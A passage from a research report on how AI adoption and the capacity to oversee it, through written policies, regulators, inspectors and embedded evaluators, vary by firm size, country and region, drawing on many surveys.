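The estimate from the British Chambers of Commerce, a business group, falls between the two. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*, a page from a research institute at the University of Essex, reports that 54% of firms in the 2026 survey used AI, up from 35% in 2025 and 25% in 2024. Firms that take part in a business group's research may be more active than average, so the level is doubtful. The trend is more useful if the same kinds of firm answered each year, and it suggests rapid growth among firms of the size the group mostly represents.

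### Why large firms adopt more

*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) used regressions on firm-level data from 15 OECD countries to compare firms that differ in size but are alike in other measured ways. The comparison allowed for sector because large firms might be more common in industries that suit AI. Larger firms still used more advanced technology.

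Sector also matters a great deal. In May 2026, 39.7% of American firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers, a wider gap than the one between the largest and smallest firms. The FRED Blog concludes from Ramp's data that industry matters much more than size. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on Census data, also finds a smaller gap by size than by industry. A software company with five staff may well use AI more than a construction company with 500.

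Calvino and colleagues identify three things that help firms adopt AI: their workers' education, their workers' computing skills and how digital the firm already is. Existing digitalisation matters because advanced technologies tend to build on simpler ones. A firm that keeps its customer records on paper, for instance, will struggle to have AI analyse them. Earlier ONS research also found that firms with stronger management practices were more likely to adopt AI and other advanced technologies.

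These factors are hard to separate from size. The insurer has an IT department because it has 5,000 staff. If a regression compared it only with clinics that had IT departments, size would seem to matter less, even though size is why the insurer has one. The regression would still help to show whether a small firm that acquired the same skills would adopt AI at the same rate. It could not prove that the skills cause adoption, since firms may hire skilled people because they already plan to use AI.

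Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use among younger firms, and so did the European Central Bank study, especially among firms founded around or after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Because young firms tend to be small, the gap in AI use between large and small firms of the same age is probably wider than the headline rates suggest. This may also be why American firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nine.

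Many small firms have not adopted AI because they see no use for it. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 51% of all businesses did not consider AI relevant to them, and the European Central Bank study found this view more common among smaller firms. Lack of expertise seems to matter more once a firm starts trying to adopt AI. In the ONS survey, it was a particular problem for businesses with 100 to 249 employees, about 18% of which said it had delayed adoption. Cost held back between 7% and 14% of businesses in each size class.

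Size seems to matter less for AI adoption among very large companies. Yu and colleagues found that technology companies in the S&P 500 with more employees had adopted AI further, but found no such link in other sectors. Even a company with tens of thousands of staff has to reorganise work and retrain people before AI pays off, and Yu and colleagues expect profits to dip before they rise.

### Will the gap close?

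Recent growth is often read as evidence that large firms are widening their lead. In the old Census series, adoption was 3 to 5% across all size classes in late 2023 and ranged from 7% to 13% by September 2025. In the UK, the Bennett School describes a "two-speed race", in which adoption among large firms rose from under 20% to 44% between 2023 and 2025 while small firms gained much less.

The adoption gap between large and small firms would widen at this stage even if small firms were going to catch up completely. Suppose small firms follow the same logistic curve as large ones, with a ceiling of 100%, but start later. The gap in percentage points grows until large firms are as far above 50% as small firms are below it, and then shrinks. On the American figures for October 2026, the gap between the largest and smallest firms is 17 points, and it would peak at about 20, with large firms at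 60% and small ones at 40%. On the OECD figures, the gap was 35 points in 2025 and would peak at about 39.

The OECD's adoption rate for all firms rose from 8.7% to 20.2% in two years, which implies a speed of about 0.5 a year on Griliches's formula. Under the same assumptions, small firms in 2025 were very roughly a little over three years behind large ones, and would reach the large firms' 52% around 2028.

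If small firms have a lower ceiling on adoption, part of the gap will be permanent, as it was for corn farmers on poor, dry land. If half of small firms have no use for AI, for example, their adoption rate will never get far above 50%. It seems unlikely that so many have no use for something as general as a writing and research assistant, and many firms that call AI irrelevant have probably not seen it applied to their kind of work. The European Central Bank study also found that about 80% of firms underestimated how many similar firms used AI, by an average of about 18 points. In a randomised trial, the researchers told some firms about their competitors' past investment in AI, and those firms raised their planned investment by nearly two points. Such information is cheap to provide, but it might not narrow the gap, because larger firms underestimated adoption more than smaller ones.

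Small firms may also start using AI without deciding to, as vendors add it to accounting, booking and email software through updates. Yu and colleagues argue that many firms cannot afford to build their own systems and are better off waiting until general-purpose ones are accurate enough. A small firm loses little by waiting while the systems improve. The latest US figures fit this view. Between May and October, the adoption rate rose from under 20% to 23.3% among firms with one to four employees, and from 37% to 40.7% among firms with 250 or more. Both rates rose by roughly the same number of points, so the smallest firms' rate grew faster in proportion. The comparison is imprecise because the October figures are averages and the May ones are not.

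Smaller firms could adopt AI more slowly because it is harder for them to finance. According to the European Central Bank study, much AI spending goes on software, cloud services and reorganisation, which firms can't easily use as collateral for a loan. Large firms can pay from their profits, but small and medium-sized firms rely more on grants and bank loans. Firms that already make significant use of AI also expect faster sales growth and more investment, so early adopters may find it easier to pay for further adoption.

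Large firms are already well ahead of smaller ones in scaling up AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were doing so, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Smaller" here includes companies with revenue of $900 million, which have far more money and staff than a small clinic. If many of those companies are not yet expanding their use of agents, most small firms probably aren't either, unless a vendor supplies the agent ready-made.

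Small firms will therefore probably catch up in basic AI use long before they catch up in running their own agents, as happened with basic and advanced use of the internet. The main reason for doubt is that agents can also write software. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. If that becomes easy for firms with no programmers, small firms could start running systems that nobody outside the firm has tested.

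## How unevenly are AI use and public supervision spread across regions?

In the countries where AI use is highest, more than half of working-age people use it, while in many poorer countries fewer than one in ten do. Gaps within a country can be nearly as large. Public supervisors of AI cluster in richer countries, and some of the best known deal with the companies that build AI models rather than the clinics and shops that use them.

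### Use between countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The United Arab Emirates led in the first quarter of 2026 with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%. Norway, Ireland and France were just under 50%. The United States came 21st with 31.3%, and the world figure was 17.8%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think use is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

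The gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries, was 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it had grown to 12.6 points, with use at 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's update. The gap barely changed in relative terms, as the South's rate went from 57% to 56% of the North's over that period.

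Internet access accounts for a good part of the difference. According to Microsoft, 90.1% of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. If the South had the same share of people online as the North, and its internet users took up AI at their present rate, AI use there would have been about 21% in the first quarter of 2026 instead of 15.4%, which would close nearly half the gap. This estimate is probably optimistic, since people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have fewer digital skills.

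Microsoft estimates AI use in each country by scaling up usage data from its own platforms to the whole population, adjusting for the devices people use and how many people are online. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, applied this method to 147 economies and found that use rises strongly with GDP. The estimates are less reliable in Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin.

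A country where many people use AI is not always one where many firms do. France is far ahead of the United States on Microsoft's measure, at 47.8%. But *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of workers in the United States and six European countries, found that 43% of Americans used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 32% of Europeans. It places France among the European countries with much lower adoption than the Nordic countries or Germany. Ireland is fourth in the world on Microsoft's list, yet it was one of two countries in a European Central Bank study where fewer than 65% of firms used AI, according to Cyprus Mail. Microsoft's measure includes personal use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, so surveys of workers and firms are a better guide to where employers will need oversight.

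Surveys find large differences between countries in the share of firms using AI. The OECD reports that more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI in 2025, compared with 20.2% across its members. Bick and colleagues measured only the use of AI to produce goods or services, and found rates from 9% of firms in Sweden to less than 1% in Serbia.

Differences in the amount of use are larger still. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of conversations with Claude by its share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.57, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On these figures, the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. The data cover only Claude, and people in some countries may prefer other products.

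In the same data, after adjusting for the kinds of task, people in countries that use Claude less were more likely to hand it a complete task instead of working through the task with it. People who delegate a whole task may still check the result carefully, but they have fewer chances to notice errors along the way, and many of them live in countries with few public bodies to catch those errors.

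### Use within countries

The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), an official survey of 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026, found that 60% of London businesses that handled digitised data used AI. The rate was 41% in the South East, 38% in the North West and 36% in the East of England. These percentages exclude the 14% of British businesses that handled no digitised data, so the rates for all businesses would be lower. The survey includes sole traders, whom many other surveys omit.

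The proportional gap between American states is about as large. Colorado had the highest rate of business AI use at 23.2% and West Virginia the lowest at 10.8%, according to Voronoi's *AI Usage by US Businesses in 2026*, a sponsored graphic, which is a weaker source than the Census Bureau's own tables. Western and mountain states were near the top, and the Plains and much of the rural South were near the bottom. Using the Bureau's data, Garcia Luna (2026) reported in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that the rate was 20% in Minnesota and averaged about 18% across Minnesota, Montana and the two Dakotas, so the other three states averaged a little over 17%.

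State averages can hide a wide range. The Census Bureau publishes its survey results by state and for the 25 most populous metropolitan areas (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026), so a small town's firms appear only in the state total. The University of South Florida's *2026 E-Insights Report* (2026) ranks San Jose, Austin and Boston highest among cities on the share of firms that plan to adopt AI in the next six months. Plans are a weaker measure than use, though one would expect these cities to lead.

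*The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* (Garbers and Gregory, 2026) found that European firms using AI clustered in urban regions. Buarque, Casas and colleagues (2026) found that individual workers use AI fairly widely across European regions, while adoption by firms is concentrated in rich regions with highly educated people. A worker in a poor region may therefore be using AI at a firm that has never decided to adopt it, where nobody would have set up logs or written a procedure for it.

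### How much of the gap is really about place?

London has many consultancies and software companies. A region with more farms and hotels would have a lower AI adoption rate even if its firms were as likely to use AI as London firms in the same industries. Researchers can remove this effect by calculating each region's rate as if all regions had the same mix of industries.

*AI adoption by firms in Luxembourg and neighbouring countries* (Garbers, Gathmann and Gregory, 2026) estimates the share of firms using AI in four countries. An AI model read the websites of more than three million firms and judged whether each used AI, agreeing with human judgement 94% of the time. In 2024 the rate was 23% in Luxembourg, 16% in Germany, 10% in France and 8% in Belgium. Luxembourg is a financial centre, and finance made up 31.5% of its firms in the data, compared with 5.9% across the four countries. About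 43% of Luxembourg's financial firms used AI, so finance contributed around 13.5 percentage points to the country's rate. If finance had made up only 5.9% of its firms, it would have contributed 2.5 points.

When Garbers and colleagues adjusted all four countries to the same mix of industries, Luxembourg's rate fell to 14.3%, just below Germany's 14.8%. Luxembourg's whole lead over Germany therefore came from its industries. Belgium's rate was still only 8.4%, so its gap with Germany hardly changed. A website may not mention the AI a firm uses, and firms in some countries may advertise it more than others, but the ranking is close to that of the official European statistics.

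Firm size explains much less of the regional difference in AI adoption when every firm counts equally than when workers are counted, because large firms are so rare. On the American figures for October 2026, doubling the share of firms with 250 or more employees from 0.9% to 1.8% would raise a region's adoption rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, while Colorado is 12 points ahead of West Virginia.

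Bick and colleagues estimated that 55% of the American lead over Europe in workers' AI use, or about six of the 11 points, would disappear if workers in both places had the same ages, education, occupations, industries and sizes of employer. Occupation, industry and firm size mattered more than age or education. Together with whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, these factors accounted for nearly all the gap. The researchers do not claim that encouragement causes use. Managers may encourage AI most where staff have already found it useful.

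National rules and institutions may also affect adoption. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. Firms adopted more AI where industries had invested more in computer training and management, and less where countries had strict rules on hiring and firing or heavy regulation of digital markets. These are associations, and the study did not measure supervision of AI. If heavier regulation slows adoption, some places will have more supervisors but fewer firms using AI to supervise.

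Place seems to matter, but largely through things that a place could change, such as management and skills. A firm in West Virginia can buy the same AI products as one in Colorado, but it may have more trouble finding help to oversee them, just as firms outside the big cities had more trouble finding help with the early internet.

### Where the supervisors are

There are two main kinds of supervisor. Safety or security institutes test AI models but usually cannot issue orders. Regulators can investigate firms and impose penalties, and most already do this in other areas, such as medicines, privacy or consumer protection.

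In November 2024, ten members founded an international network of AI safety institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 25 economies with the highest AI use on Microsoft's list for early 2026, 18 were founding members or belonged to the EU. The other seven were the United Arab Emirates, Norway, New Zealand, Qatar, Israel, Switzerland and Taiwan. Kenya was the only African founder, and no founder was from Latin America. Membership is a crude measure of public supervision, since a country outside the network may have a capable body. India, for example, announced a safety institute in January 2025.

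The EU divides AI supervision between the European Commission and the member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which can investigate AI systems on sale or in use there, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify them. Many states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. Spain already had a dedicated AI agency. In September 2025, Italy gave the work to its existing digital and cybersecurity agencies, and Ireland named 15 existing regulators.

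A regulator can be named without having any staff who understand AI, so the Act also requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff. The first reports were due in August 2025, and the next are due in August 2027. Ireland's approach helps the clinic, because a health regulator already knows how clinics work, but it spreads AI specialists thinly, since each of the 15 regulators would need at least one.

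The United States has no general AI regulator. Its federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with companies on a voluntary basis. State attorneys general can usually act against firms that deceive consumers, with or without AI. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that put its attorney general in charge, then postponed its start. Attorneys general also handle fraud, antitrust and many other matters, so the size of an office is a poor guide to how many of its staff could examine an AI system.

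Countries fall into three rough groups when their supervision of AI is compared with their use of it. South Korea, in the first group, has a safety institute and a general AI law that took effect in January 2026, and 40.6% of its working-age people used AI in the second quarter of that year. The United Kingdom, in the second, has heavy use and a well-staffed institute, but the institute has no power to inspect firms, so supervision of the firms that use AI is weaker than it looks. The same is true of much of the United States. The third group has light use and no specialised supervisor, and probably includes many of the countries with use below 10%. Most of these countries do have health ministries, banking supervisors or courts, which may be the only protection people have from faulty AI systems.

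### Supervisors per thousand adopters

In 2025, the AI Office had more than 125 staff, according to the Commission, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Both may well have grown since. For a fair comparison, the adopters counted here are firms with ten or more employees, the smallest size the European survey covers.

The UK has roughly 270,000 such firms. The Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of them, or around 94,500, used AI in June 2026. The EU has between 1.5 and 2 million such firms. Bick and colleagues report that 4% of them used AI for production in 2025 and that about five times as many used it for any business purpose, which gives about 20%, or 300,000 to 400,000 adopters.

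| | Adopting firms with 10 or more employees | Staff in 2025 | Staff per thousand adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AI Security Institute | about 94,500 | just over 100 (technical) | about 1.1 |
| EU, AI Office | 300,000–400,000 | about 125 | 0.3–0.4 |

The British ratio is about three times the European one, but the comparison overstates the UK's lead. The EU figure leaves out everyone who works on AI in the 27 national governments. British regulators also have staff who deal with AI, but the institute's own staff study models and do not visit firms.

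If inspectors had to visit firms and each could examine 50 a year, an adopter with at least ten employees would get a visit about once in 20 years at the British ratio and about once in 50 to 65 years at the European one. A visit every five years would take about 380 inspectors in the UK and 1,200 to 1,600 in the EU, or around 45 to 60 per member state. Smaller firms, which are most of the adopters, would still get no visits.

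Inspectors would not need to visit every adopter. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements poses little danger, and the AI Act's stricter duties apply mainly to uses it classes as high-risk. If one adopter in ten had a use serious enough to inspect, the EU would need 120 to 160 inspectors to visit those firms once every five years. The AI Office had about that many staff in 2025, but the inspectors would have to be spread across 27 countries and speak the local languages.

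### Can a country borrow its supervision?

The case for centralising supervision is strong when the fault is in the model. If an update makes the clinic's note-taking product leave out drug allergies, it probably does so in every clinic that uses the product. One well-equipped laboratory could find the fault for all of them, and 27 laboratories would mostly repeat its work. Specialists are scarce, and a small country would struggle to hire enough to test an advanced model. Medicines regulators already work this way in part, as many smaller countries rely on larger countries' assessments when deciding whether to approve a drug.

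Tests run in another country are less useful to a regulator when the product behaves differently at home, and language is the clearest example. Microsoft reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89% on a standard knowledge test in English and 80% on the Japanese version. A Japanese regulator relying on the English result would have expected about half as many errors as the model made in Japanese. OpenAI's later model GPT-5 closed this gap, scoring 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on a harder version of the test. But Japanese is a major language with many professional exams to test on. A country whose language few developers test would have no such score, and a foreign laboratory has little reason to produce one.

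Other faults come from how people use the system. A clinic might let the software file notes before the doctor has read them, or record consultations in a noisy shared room. The vendor's product could then produce dangerous notes in that clinic even if it had passed every test abroad. Somebody has to look at the clinic's records, talk to its staff and have the legal power to make the clinic stop. The British institute could not do this anywhere, and the AI Office could not easily do it in a village in Portugal.

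A local inspector has a different weakness, which is a small sample. Lost allergies would be so rare at any one clinic that an inspector who spends a day there may well see none. Ten countries that pooled their reports would be far more likely to spot the pattern than any one of them alone, provided each had someone to collect the reports.

Central testing therefore looks like the better use of scarce specialists, and a small country loses little by relying on tests done elsewhere. But it cannot import the authority to act on the results. A poorer country with light AI use could start with two or three people inside its health or banking regulator who follow foreign test results, take complaints in the local language and can order a product off the market. That would be far cheaper than an AI institute and would be in place before AI use reaches the levels of Singapore or the Emirates.

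## Where do the people and procedures for overseeing AI sit now?

Among British businesses that use AI, large ones are seven times as likely as micro ones to have a formal written policy on it. They are also much more likely to train staff in computer security and to have a plan for security failures. Small businesses check AI output about as often as large ones, but mostly without a set procedure. The people who know most about how AI models fail work for a few developers, or for the outside evaluators that two of those developers have given access since October 2026.

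### Who has a written policy?

The best evidence comes from the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, whose interviewers asked 1,870 businesses that used AI about their policies. Among these businesses, 56% of large ones had a formal written policy, compared with 22% of medium ones, 17% of small ones, 8% of micro ones and 3% of sole traders. About four in five of the survey's interviews were by telephone and the rest were online, and the statisticians weighted the answers by size and sector to match the country's businesses.

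Across all sizes, 5% of businesses had a formal policy and another 12% had an informal policy or guidance, so 17% had some kind of policy. The survey's executive summary gives 17% as the share with no policy, which can't be right. About 46% of the businesses had not heard of any official guidance on AI, and only 7% of those had a policy, so at least 43% of all the businesses had none.

The table below applies the survey's rates to rough counts of British businesses: 4.3 million sole traders, 1.2 million micro businesses, 220,000 small ones, 40,000 medium ones and 8,000 large ones. As before, the number using AI excludes businesses that handle no digitised data.

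| | Businesses using AI | Share with a formal AI policy | Businesses with a formal AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole traders | 1,430,000 | 3% | 43,000 |
| Micro | 450,000 | 8% | 36,000 |
| Small | 111,000 | 17% | 19,000 |
| Medium | 23,000 | 22% | 5,000 |
| Large | 6,300 | 56% | 3,500 |
| All | 2,020,000 | 5% | 107,000 |

Large businesses have only about 3% of the formal policies, while sole traders and micro businesses have about three quarters. But the large businesses' policies apply to far more people. A sole trader's policy applies mostly to the sole trader, while 3,500 large businesses, with at least 250 staff each, employ at least 875,000 people.

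The share of firms using AI that had informal guidance did not vary with size. If it was about 12% in every size class, then 68% of the large firms using AI and 20% of the micro ones had a policy of some kind. Part of the gap therefore reflects whether firms write their rules down. The owner of a four-person firm can tell everyone directly which tools to use and what not to paste into them, while an insurer with 5,000 staff needs written rules.

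Businesses in regulated industries are also more likely to have a formal policy. Among businesses that use AI, 20% in finance and insurance had one, compared with 4% in professional, scientific and technical services and 2% in wholesale and retail. The professional services figure is more worrying than the wholesale and retail one, because more than half of professional services businesses use AI and many sell advice that clients cannot easily check.

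Among firms using AI, 30% of those that understood the official guidance had a formal policy, compared with 1% of those that had never heard of it. Guidance may prompt firms to write policies, or firms may discover the guidance while writing a policy. Firm size could also explain much of the link. Among large firms using AI, 40% understood the guidance, compared with 10% of all firms using AI, and a large business is more likely to have a lawyer who both reads guidance and writes policies.

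The picture for smaller firms looks similar elsewhere. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* draws on a late-2024 survey of a representative sample of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in seven countries. Of those using generative AI, a third or fewer had set internal guidelines, trained staff or looked into the legal issues. Outright bans were rare, at 2%, so most of the others had left the matter to whoever was using the tool.

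Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* reports much higher figures, with 55% of small organisations and 77% of large ones having an AI policy. But it defines "small" as 500 employees or fewer, which includes many firms that official statistics call large. Gradient Flow recruited its 351 respondents through newsletters, industry partners and online advertising, and the survey's sponsor, a company called Pacific AI, helped recruit through its own newsletter. Subscribers to AI newsletters probably work for organisations that pay more attention to AI than most.

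### Who has the job?

Figures on AI governance jobs by employer size are scarce. Gradient Flow's respondents reported a role or office for AI governance at 36% of organisations with up to 500 employees, 64% of those with 501 to 5,000 and 62% of larger ones. Only about 100 respondents came from the smallest group, and even a random sample of that size could be off by nine points either way. The question also allowed only yes or no, so a company lawyer who spends one afternoon a month on AI counts the same as a department of twenty.

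Still, the pattern fits the fixed cost of a reviewer, which almost any organisation with more than a few hundred employees can afford. But the person in that role may not know enough to do it well. Large organisations in the survey were more likely than others to name a lack of internal knowledge as an obstacle to governing AI (42%), while smaller ones more often named a lack of budget. A large organisation has more systems to understand, and may also be more aware of what it doesn't know.

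Job titles in cyber security give a firmer idea of whom small firms employ. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers a random sample of 2,112 British businesses, excluding sole traders and businesses with no computers or online presence. Ipsos interviewed them by telephone or online between August and December 2025, asking to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. In micro businesses, only 3% of these people worked in an IT role, and most were chief executives, owners or other senior managers. In small businesses the most common title was office manager. Even in large businesses only 39% were IT directors or other IT staff, though DSIT warns that Ipsos did not always reach the specialist.

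Such owners have the authority to stop a faulty system but usually lack expertise, which small firms often seek informally. One micro business owner told Ipsos that their grandchildren gave them advice but went "too deep".

The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) reports that 32% of 2,018 firms with fewer than 250 employees turned to internet searches for digital skills, 29% to outside consultants, 24% to people they knew, and 21% to generative AI. A firm that asks a chatbot how to check AI output will probably get sensible general advice, but the chatbot can't identify which of the firm's own records are wrong.

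These percentages are only a rough guide. The firms were customers of online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten and already sold or worked online, so small firms in general probably have less digital expertise. Of the firms surveyed, 1,376 were Japanese and 23 were American, but most of the averages give each of the 12 countries equal weight, so in those averages the two groups count equally.

Some small firms use AI for work that nobody there can judge. In the late 2024 survey, 39% of the firms that used generative AI and had experienced a skill gap said AI had helped make up for it. This may be very good for the business. A bakery that could never afford a marketing manager can now produce decent advertisements, and a bad advertisement does little harm. But if the bakery has AI draft its employment contracts, it has nobody who would spot a missing clause. In the same survey, 14% said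 that generative AI had made them less reliant on outside contractors, some of whom used to catch such mistakes.

### Training and plans for failure

Cyber security is a useful guide to how firms might come to handle AI, because businesses have had much longer to organise for it. Both need trained staff, someone in charge and a plan for when something goes wrong. The table shows DSIT's results.

| | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
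|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal policy covering cyber security | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Board member responsible for cyber security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% |
| Staff training or awareness sessions in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Business continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% |

The share of businesses with a formal incident response plan also rose with size, from 21% of micro businesses to 57% of medium ones and 76% of large ones. The figures for large businesses come from only 155 interviews, so they could be off by about six points, but the gaps between the groups are far larger than that. Large businesses also report more breaches, which gives them more reason to prepare.

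The gap is widest for training, which large businesses are six times as likely as micro ones to have done. Even a ten-minute talk from the boss might count as awareness raising, so 14% is low. It's less worrying in a business of two people, where the person who knows the rules may also do the work.

A cyber plan would help only partly with an AI failure. If the clinic had a plan for ransomware, in which criminals lock files and demand payment, its staff would know whom to call and how to run a day's appointments on paper. They could do the same on the day they switched off the note-taking software. But a ransomware attack is obvious, whereas allergies missing from notes are easy to overlook, and the plan would probably not explain how to work out which notes were wrong or how far back to look.

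Few businesses have adapted their security to AI. Of the 31% that were using AI, adopting it or considering it, 24% had practices in place to manage its security risks. Another 38% of this group planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans. DSIT doesn't break these answers down by business size. The group includes businesses that had not yet adopted AI, so the share with practices in place may be higher among those already using it.

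We also can't assume that small businesses will steadily catch up. The British government has published the cyber survey since 2016 and run publicity campaigns alongside it, yet only about a fifth of micro businesses have an incident plan. In the latest year, the share of small businesses with a formal cyber policy fell from 59% to 52%, and the share with a continuity plan that covers cyber security fell from 53% to 44%. According to the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 29% of employers that handled personal data had trained existing staff in data protection in 2021 to 2022, but only 11% had in 2025 to 2026. Some of these declines may be sampling error, but firms do seem to lose interest after the first push.

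The OECD's platform customers do no better on security, even though they work online. About 46% had no security measures or only minimal ones, 12% gave formal digital security training, and 7% had an outside expert assess their security at least once a year.

The main figures on AI-specific plans come from Gradient Flow. Its respondents reported a playbook for AI incidents at 36% of small organisations, 62% of medium ones and 51% of large ones, and annual training in the safe use of AI at 41%, 79% and 59%. If these figures are right, large organisations are behind medium ones, perhaps because it takes longer to reach 50,000 people than 2,000.

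Two inconsistencies give reason to doubt the survey's figures. About 65% of respondents said their organisation trained employees every year in the safe development and use of AI, but only 22% selected regular AI literacy training from a list of governance practices. The survey report also gives two figures for the share of small organisations that monitor their AI systems in use, 9% in its key findings and 29% in its conclusion. Either is consistent with the 48% it gives for all organisations, so that figure doesn't show which is right. The discrepancy matters because monitoring is the practice that would catch the clinic's lost allergies.

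### Does a policy amount to capacity?

Most AI policies probably tell staff what they may do with AI. Of British businesses with a policy, 62% said it covered AI's access to their data and files, which is about 11% of all businesses using AI. Such a rule could stop a receptionist from pasting patients' names into a public chatbot, but someone would still have to check the AI's output to notice that an allergy was missing.

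Small firms do surprisingly well at keeping people involved in AI outputs. In DSIT's survey of AI adoption in early 2025, 84% of the 700 businesses that used AI said people checked its outputs or gave at least some input to them, and only 2% said nobody did. The share was 87% for both large and micro businesses and 77% for mid-sized ones. Mid-sized firms may have a lower share because they have too many AI users for the owner to watch and too few to justify a specialist, although the survey can't confirm this.

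The survey misses unapproved use, and people are reluctant to admit that they don't check AI output. The follow-up interviews are more informative. Most businesses said that someone always reviewed the output, but the reviewer was usually the person who had asked AI for it. Only a few businesses had a specific procedure, typically a checklist, and some didn't check at all. A large firm in the farming, industry and energy group used ChatGPT for time-saving tasks and thought that this needed "no oversight".

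Even if micro and large businesses check AI equally often, large businesses may learn more because they have enough results to compare. But they often don't know how many of their staff use AI, so they can't be sure what there is to oversee. They also connect AI more closely to their own systems, and a tool with access to the customer database can do more damage than a chatbot without it. According to the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 57% of large AI users had built AI tools into existing business systems, compared with 27% of micro businesses and 18% of sole traders.

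So the 44% of large AI users with no formal policy may be a bigger problem than the 92% of micro AI users without one. Based on the figures in the first table, there are about 2,800 of these large businesses, with at least 690,000 employees in total. Some have informal guidance, but that works best where everyone knows one another.

Having documents may also make an organisation overconfident. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (July 2026) reported on a survey of more than 500 leaders of American enterprises. Of these, 74% said their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today, while 27% described their AI governance programme as fully mature. The two answers are compatible, since a programme can be good enough to pass an audit and still have room to improve.

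Although 74% of the organisations believed they could pass an audit, only 57% had a formal AI governance policy and only 44% had documented procedures for responding to AI incidents. At least 17% therefore believed they could pass without a policy, and at least 30% without incident procedures. An audit that approved an organisation with neither would not be thorough. Schellman sells AI audits and has a reason to find that companies overrate themselves, but the figures come from the respondents' own answers. Schellman does not break down the results by company size.

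All of these surveys rely on organisations' descriptions of themselves. A more direct test would be to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The insurer could slip 50 faulty summaries into a week's work. The clinic could run the test with recordings of made-up patients, which would take an afternoon. A firm that caught 45 of the 50 errors without a policy would have more oversight capacity than one that caught 15 with a long policy.

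### Developers and the evaluators inside them

The companies that train AI models know the most about how those models fail. Their researchers can examine a model's inner workings, compare it with unreleased versions and run thousands of tests in a day. Until recently, most outside evaluators had much less access.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff members the kind of access its own employees have. METR is a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous that might be. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

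OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR again and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models. Each of the four works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

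Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both have inside access, but bank examiners work for a government agency that can order the bank to change what it is doing. METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement, and their influence comes mainly from what they publish. They have the expertise and information that oversight requires, but little of the authority.

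This expertise may take a long time to reach ordinary firms if it spreads as slowly as the development jobs that Kalyani and colleagues traced. A clinic would also ask different questions from the embedded evaluators, who test whether a model would deceive its developers or help someone build a weapon. A model could pass every such test and still leave one allergy in fifty out of a clinic's notes, because the omissions might come from how the note-taking company instructs the model or shortens the transcript.

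When evaluators find something that matters to ordinary users, somebody at the firm has to hear about it. Large businesses are also better placed for this. According to DSIT, 48% of them formally review the security risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 22% of small businesses and 12% of micro businesses. But even among the American enterprises in the Schellman survey, only 36% of boards regularly discussed the risks from other companies' AI. A warning about a model would probably reach the insurer through whoever reviews its suppliers. The clinic would have to rely on the note-taking company to read the warning, recognise that it applied to the product and fix the problem.

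## Where will AI accidents concentrate?

Large firms probably account for most of the harm from AI accidents now, because they employ most of the people who work at firms that use AI. Small firms may do more harm per use of AI, but few of their accidents appear in public records. The largest accidents could come from suppliers, when a single fault affects thousands of small customers at once.

### Expected harm

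The harm to expect from a group of firms in a year is

expected harm = number of AI systems in use × chance that a system fails × harm per failure

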